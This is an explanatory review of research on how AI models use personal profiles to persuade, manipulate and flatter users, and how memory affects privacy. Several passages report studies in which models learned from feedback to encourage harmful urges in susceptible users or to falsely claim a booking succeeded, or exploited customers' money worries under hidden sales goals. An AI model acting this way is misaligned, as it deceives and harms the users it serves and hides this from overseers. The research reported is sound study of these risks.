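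Most of these tests compared a message that suited the reader with one written for a different kind of person. Only the last experiment compared personalised messages with generic ones. The researchers already had personality scores for its 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an advertisement for a weekend in Rome that suited their most unusual trait. People who saw this version before the generic one said they would spend $117 more on the trip than people who saw the generic one first. When the researchers compared each person's answers to both versions, the gap was $58. The same comparisons for trainers found no clear difference. Participants also only said what they would spend, and nobody had to book a trip.

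### GPT-4 against human debaters

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people hold ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, and rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. In half of the debates, the opponent saw the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

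When GPT-4 had these six facts, the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when two people debated without the facts (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This means that when GPT-4 and a human debater were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time (odds of 1.812 to 1, or 1.812 ÷ 2.812).

That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. GPT-4 without the facts had odds 21.9% higher than a human debater's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the facts appear to have raised GPT-4's odds by about 49%. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues originally called this gain statistically significant, but withdrew that claim in September because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The interval for the gain runs from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07),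 and they now advise caution in crediting GPT-4's advantage to personalisation alone.

A gain of 49% would still be large if it were real, but only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to distinguish a large benefit from none.

It is also unclear how the facts would have helped. Human debaters who had them did no better than those who didn't, and GPT-4's writing had much the same style and tone with or without them. The result is harder to apply elsewhere because participants argued for a side they had not chosen. They tended to end the debate more convinced of that side than before, except when they faced GPT-4 and it had their personal information.

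### Written political messages

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared personalised and generic messages in a much larger experiment. GPT-4 wrote messages on four political issues while 8,587 people took a survey, and it tailored some of the messages to the demographic and political details respondents had just given. The personalised messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20.

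The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.226). That P value implies a margin of error of about 2.2 points, so the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3.6 points to a gain of about 0.8. Changing the number and type of personal details did not change the overall result.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with over 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and the other on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 tried to move people away from their existing opinion in one of four ways: a generic message, a message tailored to their traits and beliefs, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that encouraged them to find their own reasons for changing their mind. The first three were about equally effective and the interview was often the weakest, although the researchers had expected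 the effects to increase in the order listed. Most of the effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. The tailored message did not outperform the generic one by more than about 1.5 points, the smallest difference the experiments could reliably detect.

Argyle and colleagues also had a language model summarise the main argument of each message in a sentence. The tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments. This helped the experiment by keeping argument quality constant, but it also means the result provides little evidence about an AI that uses a profile to choose a different argument.

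### Conversations with voters

A conversation gives an AI more chances to use what it knows about someone. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had an AI argue for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in conversations with 2,118 people before Poland's 2025 presidential election. Participants then rated their preference between the two candidates on a 100-point scale. Those who talked to the pro-Nawrocki AI ended up 9.9 points closer to him than those who talked to the pro-Trzaskowski AI.

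This gap was 1.6 points smaller when the AI did not personalise its arguments, a difference that could be due to chance, and 7.7 points smaller when it did not use facts and evidence. Facts therefore mattered much more than personalisation in this experiment, but personalisation could still have a substantial benefit. The 95% interval for the effect of removing personalisation runs from a gap 6.0 points smaller to one 2.9 points larger, and 6.0 points is more than half of the whole effect.

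Personalisation made a clearer difference to one secondary result. Trzaskowski's supporters said they were more likely to vote after talking to the AI that backed him than after talking to the one that backed his opponent, Nawrocki. The difference was 4.4 points with personalisation and disappeared without it. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such difference, and with this many secondary results a few will look significant by chance. Testing whether personalisation does more to get supporters to the polls than to change minds would need a new experiment.

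### The most precise estimate

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes. The journal version (2025) reports 76,977 participants.

They tried three methods of personalisation:

- The prompt included the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it.
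- The researchers fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the person's opinion, reasons and nine further details, such as age, party and trust in AI.
- A second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would persuade, used the same details to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies.

Across all three methods, personalisation added an average of 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. Other changes to the AI added much more.

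| Change | Added effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computation in the model's training | 1.59 |
| A prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing the most persuasive of several replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

The AI moved opinion by 8.34 points when its prompt only told it to be as persuasive as possible. The 0.43 points from personalisation are about 5% of that. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so personalisation had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. The claims did not have to be true to persuade. When told to concentrate on facts, the newer GPT-4o was the most persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under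 other prompts.

This estimate is consistent with the two experiments on written messages, which were too small to detect a gain of 0.43 points. The AI in this research had people's own explanations of what they thought, as well as demographic details. The third method is particularly informative because it learned which replies had changed people's opinions in tens of thousands of conversations, rather than depending on a language model's assumptions about what appeals to, say, older conservatives.

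The AI was less persuasive with two prompts for adapting its approach to the listener than with the basic prompt. One prompt was to appeal to the person's core moral values, and the other was to draw out the person's views before arguing. The AI may have done worse because spending its few turns on questions left less room for evidence.

### When the profile describes someone else

Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, tested what happens when an AI personalises a message for the wrong person. In two experiments, 658 and 642 Americans each read six social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 had written half of the posts and people had written the rest. Some posts were generic, and others were written for readers of a particular age group, sex, political leaning and religiosity. The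 "falsely personalised" posts were written for the reader's opposite on these traits, so an older, religious, right-leaning man would see a post for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, personalised posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, personalised posts received an average of 13.7% of the bonus and generic posts 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The second experiment reused GPT-4.5's posts but had new human posts, this time written for people like the writers themselves. The improvement may therefore have come from better human writing or from chance, although the researchers found no clear sign that the benefit of personalisation depended on whether a person or GPT-4.5 wrote the post.

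Readers also rated how persuasive the posts were, on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages from the second experiment:

| Author | Generic | Personalised | Falsely personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 4.94 | 4.93 | 4.55 |
| People | 4.40 | 4.53 | 4.44 |

Personalising GPT-4.5's posts to the right reader did not make them more persuasive, but personalising them to the wrong reader made them 0.39 points less persuasive. If the researchers had compared only these two kinds of post, they would have found a 0.38-point advantage for the correctly personalised ones and might have concluded that personalisation works. Most of the 2024 advertising tests made that kind of comparison, so part of the effect they found may come from mismatched messages putting readers off.

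For the human posts, the differences between the three columns could be due to chance. GPT-4.5 may have tailored its posts more heavily, which would make a mismatch easier to notice. A persuader with an unreliable profile could then do better by ignoring it. If the travel agency's assistant wrongly assumes that Doreen is short of money, a pitch for the cheapest trip may appeal to her less than a generic one.

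### Adapting to heart rate and pupil size

A person's reactions change during a conversation, while a profile of them usually stays the same. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested whether a chatbot could become more persuasive by using people's physical reactions. The 24 participants wore a virtual reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion they held. In two of them, the chatbot received the measurements each time the person replied, along with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The participants did not learn that it could use their measurements until after the second conversation.

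While the sensing was hidden, it raised the average persuasiveness rating from 2.33 to 3.75 on a seven-point scale, a gain of 1.42 points (95% interval 0.66 to 2.17). It also appeared to affect opinions. Over all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it. (Three others started from a neutral opinion, so the researchers left them out.)

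These effects are large, but the experiment does not show that the chatbot learned anything true about the participants. It received both the measurements and extra instructions, and either could have changed its behaviour. In an earlier check, judges saw signs of emotional adaptation in almost every reply when the model had both, but in only 15% of judgements when it had the instructions alone. The measurements therefore affected what it wrote, but someone else's measurements might have done so too. The researchers did not test this, and a control like Caffier and colleagues' false personalisation would help.

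The chatbot's style also changed. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off. A more assertive chatbot might seem more persuasive regardless of what it knows about its listener.

After the participants were told about the sensing, its advantage fell to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance, and ratings dropped overall. They were always told at the halfway point, so the effect of being told cannot be separated from the effect of having already had two conversations. But the drop was sudden, which makes gradual boredom a less likely explanation.

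Disclosure did not clearly reduce the effect on people's opinions, although a study of 24 people could easily miss such a change. One participant knew about the sensing but couldn't tell what the chatbot was doing with it. People may therefore judge a chatbot more harshly after a warning without becoming better at resisting its influence. In the 2024 advertising experiments, a warning had even less effect. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements for different personalities did not clearly weaken their preference for advertisements that matched their own personality.

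### Why a profile often adds so little

Personalisation can only help if people respond differently to the same message. Salvi and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how much people's responses differ. Suppose the clinic can send smokers a message about money or one about their family. The table shows how many extra people in every 100 join the course after each message.

| | Money message | Family message |
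|---|---|---|
| First type of smoker | 10 | 8 |
| Second type of smoker | 6 | 8 |

If the two types are equally common, sending either message to everyone gains 8 people in every 100. Sending each type the better message gains 9. If the profiles identify the type correctly three times in four, the gain falls to 8.5, and if they are right half the time, they add nothing. Even perfectly accurate profiles would add nothing if the money message worked better for both types.

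The AI in this example is very persuasive, but even perfect profiles help it persuade only one more person in 100. Real profiles are far from perfect. The tests of digital twins showed that a person's background and general opinions are poor guides to their answers on an unrelated question. It may be just as hard to predict from Doreen's age, job and politics which argument would persuade her to stop smoking.

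This may also help explain why the results for advertising and politics differ. A weekend in Rome offers museums, restaurants and nightlife, and an advertisement can feature whichever the reader would enjoy most, while the best evidence for a policy may be much the same for everyone. But the advertising experiments mostly measured how people rated a message or what they said they would spend, and the political ones measured changes in opinion. People may like a message that suits them without changing their minds.

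Another reason the difference is small in conversations is that an AI without a profile can still learn about the person from what they write. By the third reply, it may know their main objection. The experiments by Lin and by Hackenburg and their colleagues therefore measured what personal information added to an AI that was already learning from the conversation. Learning from replies cannot explain the results for written messages, where the generic AI received no replies and still did as well as the personalised one.

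All of these experiments used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier. A more capable model might make better use of the same profile, but it might also write better generic arguments, so it is hard to predict whether personalization would make a bigger difference.

### An assistant with years of memory

These experiments used a few facts about each person in a single encounter. Even the richest profiles that Hackenburg and colleagues used contained an opinion, the reasons for it and nine other details. After years of conversations, Doreen's assistant might know that she started smoking again both times her brother's health got worse, that she ignores statistics about cancer, and that she once changed her mind after reading about a woman her own age. These facts would help it choose which message to send and when. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that harder-to-obtain information or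 repeated contact might produce larger effects than they found.

The assistant would also have many opportunities to persuade Doreen. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a conversation with GPT-4o on opinion remained a month later. Those figures are for the conversation as a whole, so they do not show how long the extra effect of personalisation lasts. We also cannot estimate the total effect by multiplying 0.43 points by a thousand evenings, because repeated messages might reinforce each other, or Doreen might stop listening after the first few.

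An AI's persuasiveness may depend on its relationship with the user as well as on what it knows about them. Doreen may trust an assistant that has helped her for years, and she usually asks it for help, not for a debate. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). An experiment on Reddit was closer to everyday life because it did not tell users that they were arguing with an AI, but this meant that they had not consented. None of these experiments tested an assistant that learns from its users' reactions which of them are easiest to influence.

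To test whether knowing a person makes an AI more persuasive, researchers could let consenting users spend months with an assistant that has memory. When it recommended something, such as a stop-smoking course, the researchers would decide at random whether the model could see the user's profile while writing that message. Both groups would have the same relationship with the assistant, so any difference in how many people joined would come from the model's access to the profile. Comparing people who switch memory on with people who leave it off would not isolate this effect, because the two groups probably differ in how much they trust AI. Assigning memory at random would not isolate it either, because people might follow the assistant's advice out of fondness for an assistant that remembers them.

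## When does adapting to a user become manipulation?

Using a profile to persuade someone may be unfair even though, in most experiments, profiles add little to an AI's persuasiveness. Someone who lies to a customer wrongs her even if she buys nothing. To judge whether an assistant manipulates its users, we have to look at how it tries to influence them as well as whether it succeeds.

### One suggestion, several definitions

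One evening Doreen tells her assistant that Alan has had a fall. It replies kindly, then suggests a flexible ticket to Calgary that costs £300 more than an ordinary one. Everything it says about the ticket is true. But the software chose this evening to suggest it because its records show that she accepts more suggestions when she is in a low mood.

In 2019 Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defined manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities. The ticket suggestion fits this definition, because Doreen's low mood makes her vulnerable and she doesn't know that it determined the timing. If the assistant told her that it was asking now because she tends to say yes when she is upset, the influence would no longer be hidden. The definition fits open pressure less well. Saying "Imagine how Alan would feel if you couldn't come" hides nothing, but many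 people would call it manipulative.

Other accounts focus on how the influence affects a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that can survive scrutiny. The remark about Alan's feelings fits this definition of manipulation, but the ticket is a less clear case because a woman with an ill brother may well need to change her flight. The timing undermined her reasoning if her mood made her overestimate that risk, but she may have reasoned better than on a cheerful evening if her mood made her consider a risk she had been avoiding.

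The philosopher Michael Klenk focuses instead on the influencer, who he says manipulates carelessly, without trying to help the person see good reasons. The software chose the moment when Doreen was most likely to buy, whether or not it was a good moment for her to decide, so in his view the suggestion is manipulative even if the ticket turns out to be useful.

Suppose the assistant uses the same timing to suggest the stop-smoking course that Doreen has been meaning to join. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. In their view, manipulation always harms the process, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide for herself, but it doesn't always leave her worse off. The hidden timing could therefore wrong Doreen even if the course helped her quit.

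### How manipulation can arise without anyone intending it

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that a system's design and training can lead to manipulation without the model intending it. Training on users' ratings is one way this could happen.

Suppose 1,000 users tell a chatbot that they are tempted to smoke. 980 of them would give a thumbs-up to a reply that helps them resist, and the other 20 to a reply that tells them to go ahead. A model that discourages everyone gets 980 thumbs-up, but a model that can tell the two groups apart and gives each the reply it prefers gets all 1,000. Training for thumbs-up therefore rewards the model for finding the 20 users who approve of harmful advice and giving it to them, even if the developers don't know these users exist.

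*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed this in a simulation. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, on ratings from users played by language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge, such as taking drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of the urge. The background descriptions of this minority made them appear gullible or dependent on the chatbot, while the other users appeared independent.

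Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family also became more harmful after training on this kind of feedback.

In another setting, a travel assistant's booking tool failed, and users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted it, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying but learned to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. Adding ordinary safety examples to the therapy chatbot's training did little to help, even when they made up 75% of the data.

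The targeting was also easy to miss. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the harmful replies as good for the user. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reaches its answers, but it suggests that looking for a stated intention to harm would miss most cases.

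All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed the ratings to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible users, but it does not measure how many real users would reward a chatbot for harming them.

Well-meant grading instructions can have a similar but weaker effect. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, asked a language model to write instructions for grading chatbot replies on values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded replies that validated the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided correcting the user's errors.

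The researchers then trained a small Llama model with each set of instructions, and another copy with instructions favouring the opposite value. The first group of models agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of tests and the second in 36.9%. They had chosen 20 values that seemed likely to increase such agreement. With 20 randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions.

### When a business gives the assistant a sales goal

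The recent test closest to Doreen's ticket involves a business that wants a sale but does not ask for manipulation. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models advised simulated customers choosing between two options. The researchers first recorded which option each model recommended on its own, then told the model to get the customer to choose the other one. The customer could not see these instructions.

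In one example, an airline customer who was very short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no sales goal, but when given one, it recommended the voucher and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether models targeted vulnerable customers by changing one sentence in the customer's message, for example from "Money is extremely tight for me right now" to "Money is not an issue for me right now." They measured the gap between the two versions in how often the model used this detail to push an option, then subtracted the gap found when the model had no sales goal. Across nine open models, the sales goal widened the gap by 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 points for distress. Customers who said they knew little about the subject fared slightly better than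 those who said they knew a lot.

Of the 15 models tested, 14 pushed the option they had been told to sell, and 12 used distress or money worries to do it. The newest Gemini model had effects of about 20 points for both. But GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the sales goal in at most 2.1% of its replies, so a model can refuse such instructions. When also told to hide the goal and sound balanced, the open models stopped targeting distress but still targeted money worries about as much as before.

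The models in this experiment got their goal from an instruction, not from training on feedback as in Williams and colleagues' experiment, so this is not a replication. However, the basic instruction was only to make the sale, and models given it used the customer's troubles without being told to. The customers were simulated and sent only one message each, so the results do not show how often real people would have given in.

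### Does memory make an assistant more flattering?

An assistant can also mislead its user by agreeing with her. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and Penn State had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

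Each model answered under three conditions: with no information about the student, with the student's past conversations, and with a memory profile that a language model had compiled from those conversations. The last two columns show the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
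| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Having more information about the student does not seem to explain the increase. For the two models checked, sycophancy in personal advice was not clearly related to how accurate the model's picture of the student's personality was. Some models also became more sycophantic after reading long conversations unrelated to the student. The memory profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have made the model more likely to agree.

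*Recalling Too Well* (2026) separately tested how stored memories and the surrounding instructions affect sycophancy. On science questions, giving a model extracted memories instead of the chat history multiplied sycophancy by 2.38 on average, and changing the instructions multiplied it by 1.84. Both effects were smaller on moral questions. A profile can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic than the original conversations would.

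Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a larger set of models with invented users. They counted agreement as sycophantic only when the facts or circumstances did not justify it. Putting the user's profile directly before the question raised sycophantic agreement by an average of 7.0 points. It rose in all 14 models, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

Someone else's profile made little difference, which suggests that a profile's content sometimes matters. But the researchers had written each question for a particular invented user, so the wrong profile may have been irrelevant to it. The effect of the right profile also fell to 3.9 points when they put a long conversation about science and mathematics between the profile and the question.

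Memory can affect factual answers too. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), adding a remembered but mistaken belief before a factual question made all three tested models less accurate.

Whether such flattery is manipulation depends on the definition. If Doreen asks whether she was wrong to shout at Alan's wife, a soothing answer may stop her from thinking it through, and she won't know that the assistant would have answered differently without her profile. The assistant need not have a goal that conflicts with her interests. Klenk's account fits best, because an assistant that agrees with her in order to please her is not helping her see good reasons.

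### Five days with an assistant that remembers

Most of these experiments examine what models write, but *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens to the people who use them. In this Google DeepMind trial, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days, for a total of 4,960 conversations. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of the chatbot. One kept no information between sessions, one received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, and one received a description based on a long questionnaire about the person's life and personality.

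Most changes happened in all three groups. Over the five days, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and useful, became more willing to follow its advice, and found their conversations deeper. People rated the personalised versions as much more tailored to them than the ordinary one, but personalisation did not make them feel closer to the chatbot than the ordinary version did. Nor did it clearly affect how much they regretted sharing information or how creepy they found the chatbot.

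The researchers attribute the shared changes to repeated exposure. But every group used a chatbot, so the trial cannot separate the effect of chatbot use from the effects of other things that changed during the week, such as the daily topic.

The groups differed on a few outcomes. The table compares each personalised version with the ordinary one. The figures are points on rating scales, except for the counts of personal details and accepted suggestions.

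| Outcome | Memory version | Questionnaire version |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to follow advice after the first session | 0.34 lower | 0.39 lower |
| Personal details shared in conversation | Rose faster, by 0.10 per session | No clear difference |
| Plausible AI suggestions accepted in a final task | 0.48 more | No clear difference |
| Comfort asking human experts for advice afterwards | No clear difference | 0.30 higher |
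| Belief that seeking advice from chatbots is acceptable | 0.22 lower | 0.15 lower |
| Belief that seeking care from chatbots is acceptable | 0.18 lower | No clear difference |

The first result may have little to do with personal information. The memory version had no memories at the first session, but it already had instructions on how to personalise, which could have made its advice less appealing. Willingness to follow the advice grew faster among people who used the questionnaire version, and they had largely caught up by the end.

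People who used the memory version shared more personal details, although the average difference from the ordinary version was not significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. This increase is more relevant to manipulation because these people did not report sharing more, so they may have been giving the chatbot more material to use without noticing.

The final task also tested whether people relied on the AI too much. Participants had to choose sensible new uses for a household object, and some of the AI's suggestions were impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions. The memory group accepted more of the plausible ones, but this may mean that they made better use of the chatbot.

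People who used the ordinary or memory version became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those who used the questionnaire version did not. Among the outcomes the researchers had specified in advance, this was the only difference between groups that remained significant, and they changed their planned analysis for it. They suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so is less likely to replace a friend, but they did not test this explanation.

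These results are fairly reassuring about a chatbot that uses what people have told it and has no hidden goal. They are weaker evidence about an assistant that infers a user's weaknesses, because the researchers told the models not to speculate about participants. Five days is also short compared with the years Doreen might spend with her assistant.

### How often a model manipulates and how well it works

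How often a model tries to manipulate people may not show how often it succeeds. In their March 2026 evaluation, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues measured attempts and success separately in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, and in another they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read cards that also favoured one option.

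In the policy conversations, another language model searched Gemini's replies for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when Gemini had instructions to manipulate and in 8.8% when it did not. The manipulative version was no better than the other version at changing people's minds or getting them to act in these conversations. Both versions changed people's beliefs more often than the cards did.

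The manipulative instructions made more difference for investments and supplements. The manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards on investments, and at reversing their preferences on supplements. For supplements, the version without manipulative instructions strengthened existing preferences less often than the cards did.

Some tactics may backfire. People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or raised doubts about the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have used fear and guilt mostly on people who were already resisting.

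The measure of success also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons, since a reply can contain both a sound argument and a false promise. A large effect on beliefs therefore doesn't prove that a model manipulated anyone. Repeated attempts at manipulation are still a problem even if they have little effect on beliefs. The researchers leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable people to future work.

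### Adaptation that users want

Users often want an assistant to adapt to them, and they may be right to. A good friend would speak more gently to Doreen on the evening of Alan's fall, and an assistant that ignored her mood would be less helpful and perhaps unkind. Personalisation can also make technology more accessible and teaching better suited to a student. *Tailored to you* cites research in which people preferred replies from models trained on their own preferences to those from an unpersonalised model.

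A model can use the same personal detail to protect a user or to exploit her. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4-mini was told to sell seat selection to a customer who was short of money, but it advised the customer not to pay for it. Overall, the model exploited customers with money worries less than those without them. A rule against any use of customers' vulnerabilities would have prevented this good advice as well as the exploitation.

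Jain and colleagues make a similar point about sycophancy. A model can take account of how someone sees themselves and still give constructive criticism, or recognise their political views and still present others. In Doreen's case, the model could adapt how it tells her that she was unfair to Alan's wife and still tell her.

Satisfaction is weak evidence that an adaptation is good for the user. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective increased people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. People still rated these advisers as helpful. In Williams and colleagues' study, the model learned to encourage susceptible users because they, too, were satisfied.

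A more useful test may be whether the user would still approve if she knew what the assistant was doing and why. *Tailored to you* proposes a similar standard, reflective endorsement, for the personal information people share. Doreen would probably approve of the gentler tone but object to the timing of the ticket. She might ask the assistant to suggest the stop-smoking course on bad evenings, because she is most likely to smoke then. In that case she would know about the timing, and it would serve a goal she had chosen.

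### A second AI that warns the user

Doreen can't object to a tactic she doesn't notice. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether another AI could point it out. This "warden" reads the conversation and privately warns the user, but it can't block the other model's messages or see that model's hidden instructions.

In the trial, 120 people made four decisions with an AI's help: whom to hire, what access to give a coding assistant, which strategy to present to a board, and how to invest some money. In two of the four, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a worse fund with a high fee. It achieved this goal 65.4% of the time without the warden, a second model that watched it, and 30.4% of the time with the warden. The reduction was significant for every decision except hiring. The warden was weaker than the model it watched, so protection may not require the most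 capable AI.

The AI sometimes also received the person's personality scores and answers about their knowledge of chatbots, programming and investing. This did not significantly help it. However, the estimates ranged from a loss of 19 percentage points in hiring to a gain of 20 in the board decision, so the experiment was too small to rule out a substantial effect.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden were 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the choice the AI was meant to help them reach. In the hiring task, for example, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the decision. Some of the changed choices were harmless, since people who refused a coding assistant access to a folder often offered to upload the specific files it needed instead.

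False alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 conversations are manipulative and the trial's rates hold. The warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions but stop users from making about 850 good ones with honest assistants. If both kinds of mistake were equally serious, the warden would do more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five was manipulative. A warden therefore makes more sense for large purchases from a seller's chatbot than for every evening chat.

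A warden might also miss the ticket suggestion. It would see a kind reply followed by accurate fare information, but not the sales records that explain why the assistant brought up the fare that night.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

The European Union's 2024 AI Act bans some forms of manipulation. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the distortion causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

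The Act would not protect Doreen in Hull, but it would cover the same assistant talking to a customer in Dublin. It applies whether distorting behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a company could not defend itself just by showing that it didn't intend the distortion. A regulator can also act before the harm happens. But a passing low mood is not among the listed vulnerabilities, so the regulator would probably have to show that the timing itself was a manipulative technique. Exploiting severe money worries, as some of Jiang and colleagues' models did, fits the second ban more easily.

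Significant harm would be difficult to establish. Spending £300 unnecessarily is unpleasant, but it wouldn't ruin most people who can afford to fly to Canada. If the tactic led 2% of a million customers to buy the ticket unnecessarily, they would lose £6 million in total. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues note that small harms to individuals may add up to a large one for society. Experiments can't easily provide evidence of serious harm either, because inflicting it on participants would be unethical.

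Causation is also difficult to establish. Suppose 6 in every 100 customers buy the flexible ticket when the software suggests it during a low mood, and 4 in 100 buy it when the software suggests it at random times. The timing accounts for two of the six sales, but nobody can tell which two. Each of the six customers had a plausible reason to buy, and most could not say what they would have done in a better mood. Even estimating the two extra sales requires varying the timing at random and comparing the results, which normally only the company can do.

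## What can a user model reveal, and to whom?

An assistant can harm Doreen with what it knows about her even if it never tries to influence her. While planning her flight to Calgary, she mentions that she once had a blood clot in her leg and needs an aisle seat so she can get up and walk. The assistant saves this in her profile. This is ordinary to mention when booking a flight, but she might mind very much if it appeared somewhere else.

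### One fact and three recipients

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in 2004, treats privacy as information going where it should rather than staying secret. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) lists five things that describe a flow of information: what kind it is, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms. A flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information.

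Doreen told the assistant about her old blood clot so that it could find her a seat. If it asks the airline for an aisle seat on medical grounds, it respects the terms on which she shared that information. If it also writes on her employer's leave form that she needs an extra day because of the clot, it breaks the norm, because her manager needs only the dates. But if the occupational health nurse at the school where she works asks about conditions that make long hours of standing risky, the assistant should include the clot in the answer. A rule against telling her employer about her health would wrongly prevent this.

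An advertiser has no part in booking the seat. If Doreen sees an advertisement for compression stockings because of what she said, someone has used that information for a purpose she did not intend, even if the advertiser never learns her name.

Doreen's son Craig sometimes uses her account. He asks for birthday present ideas for her, and the assistant suggests flight socks "because of her clot", which she has never told him about. The software treats everyone who uses the account as Doreen. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants that run on the user's own device, concludes that a model has to identify who is asking and whose information is at stake.

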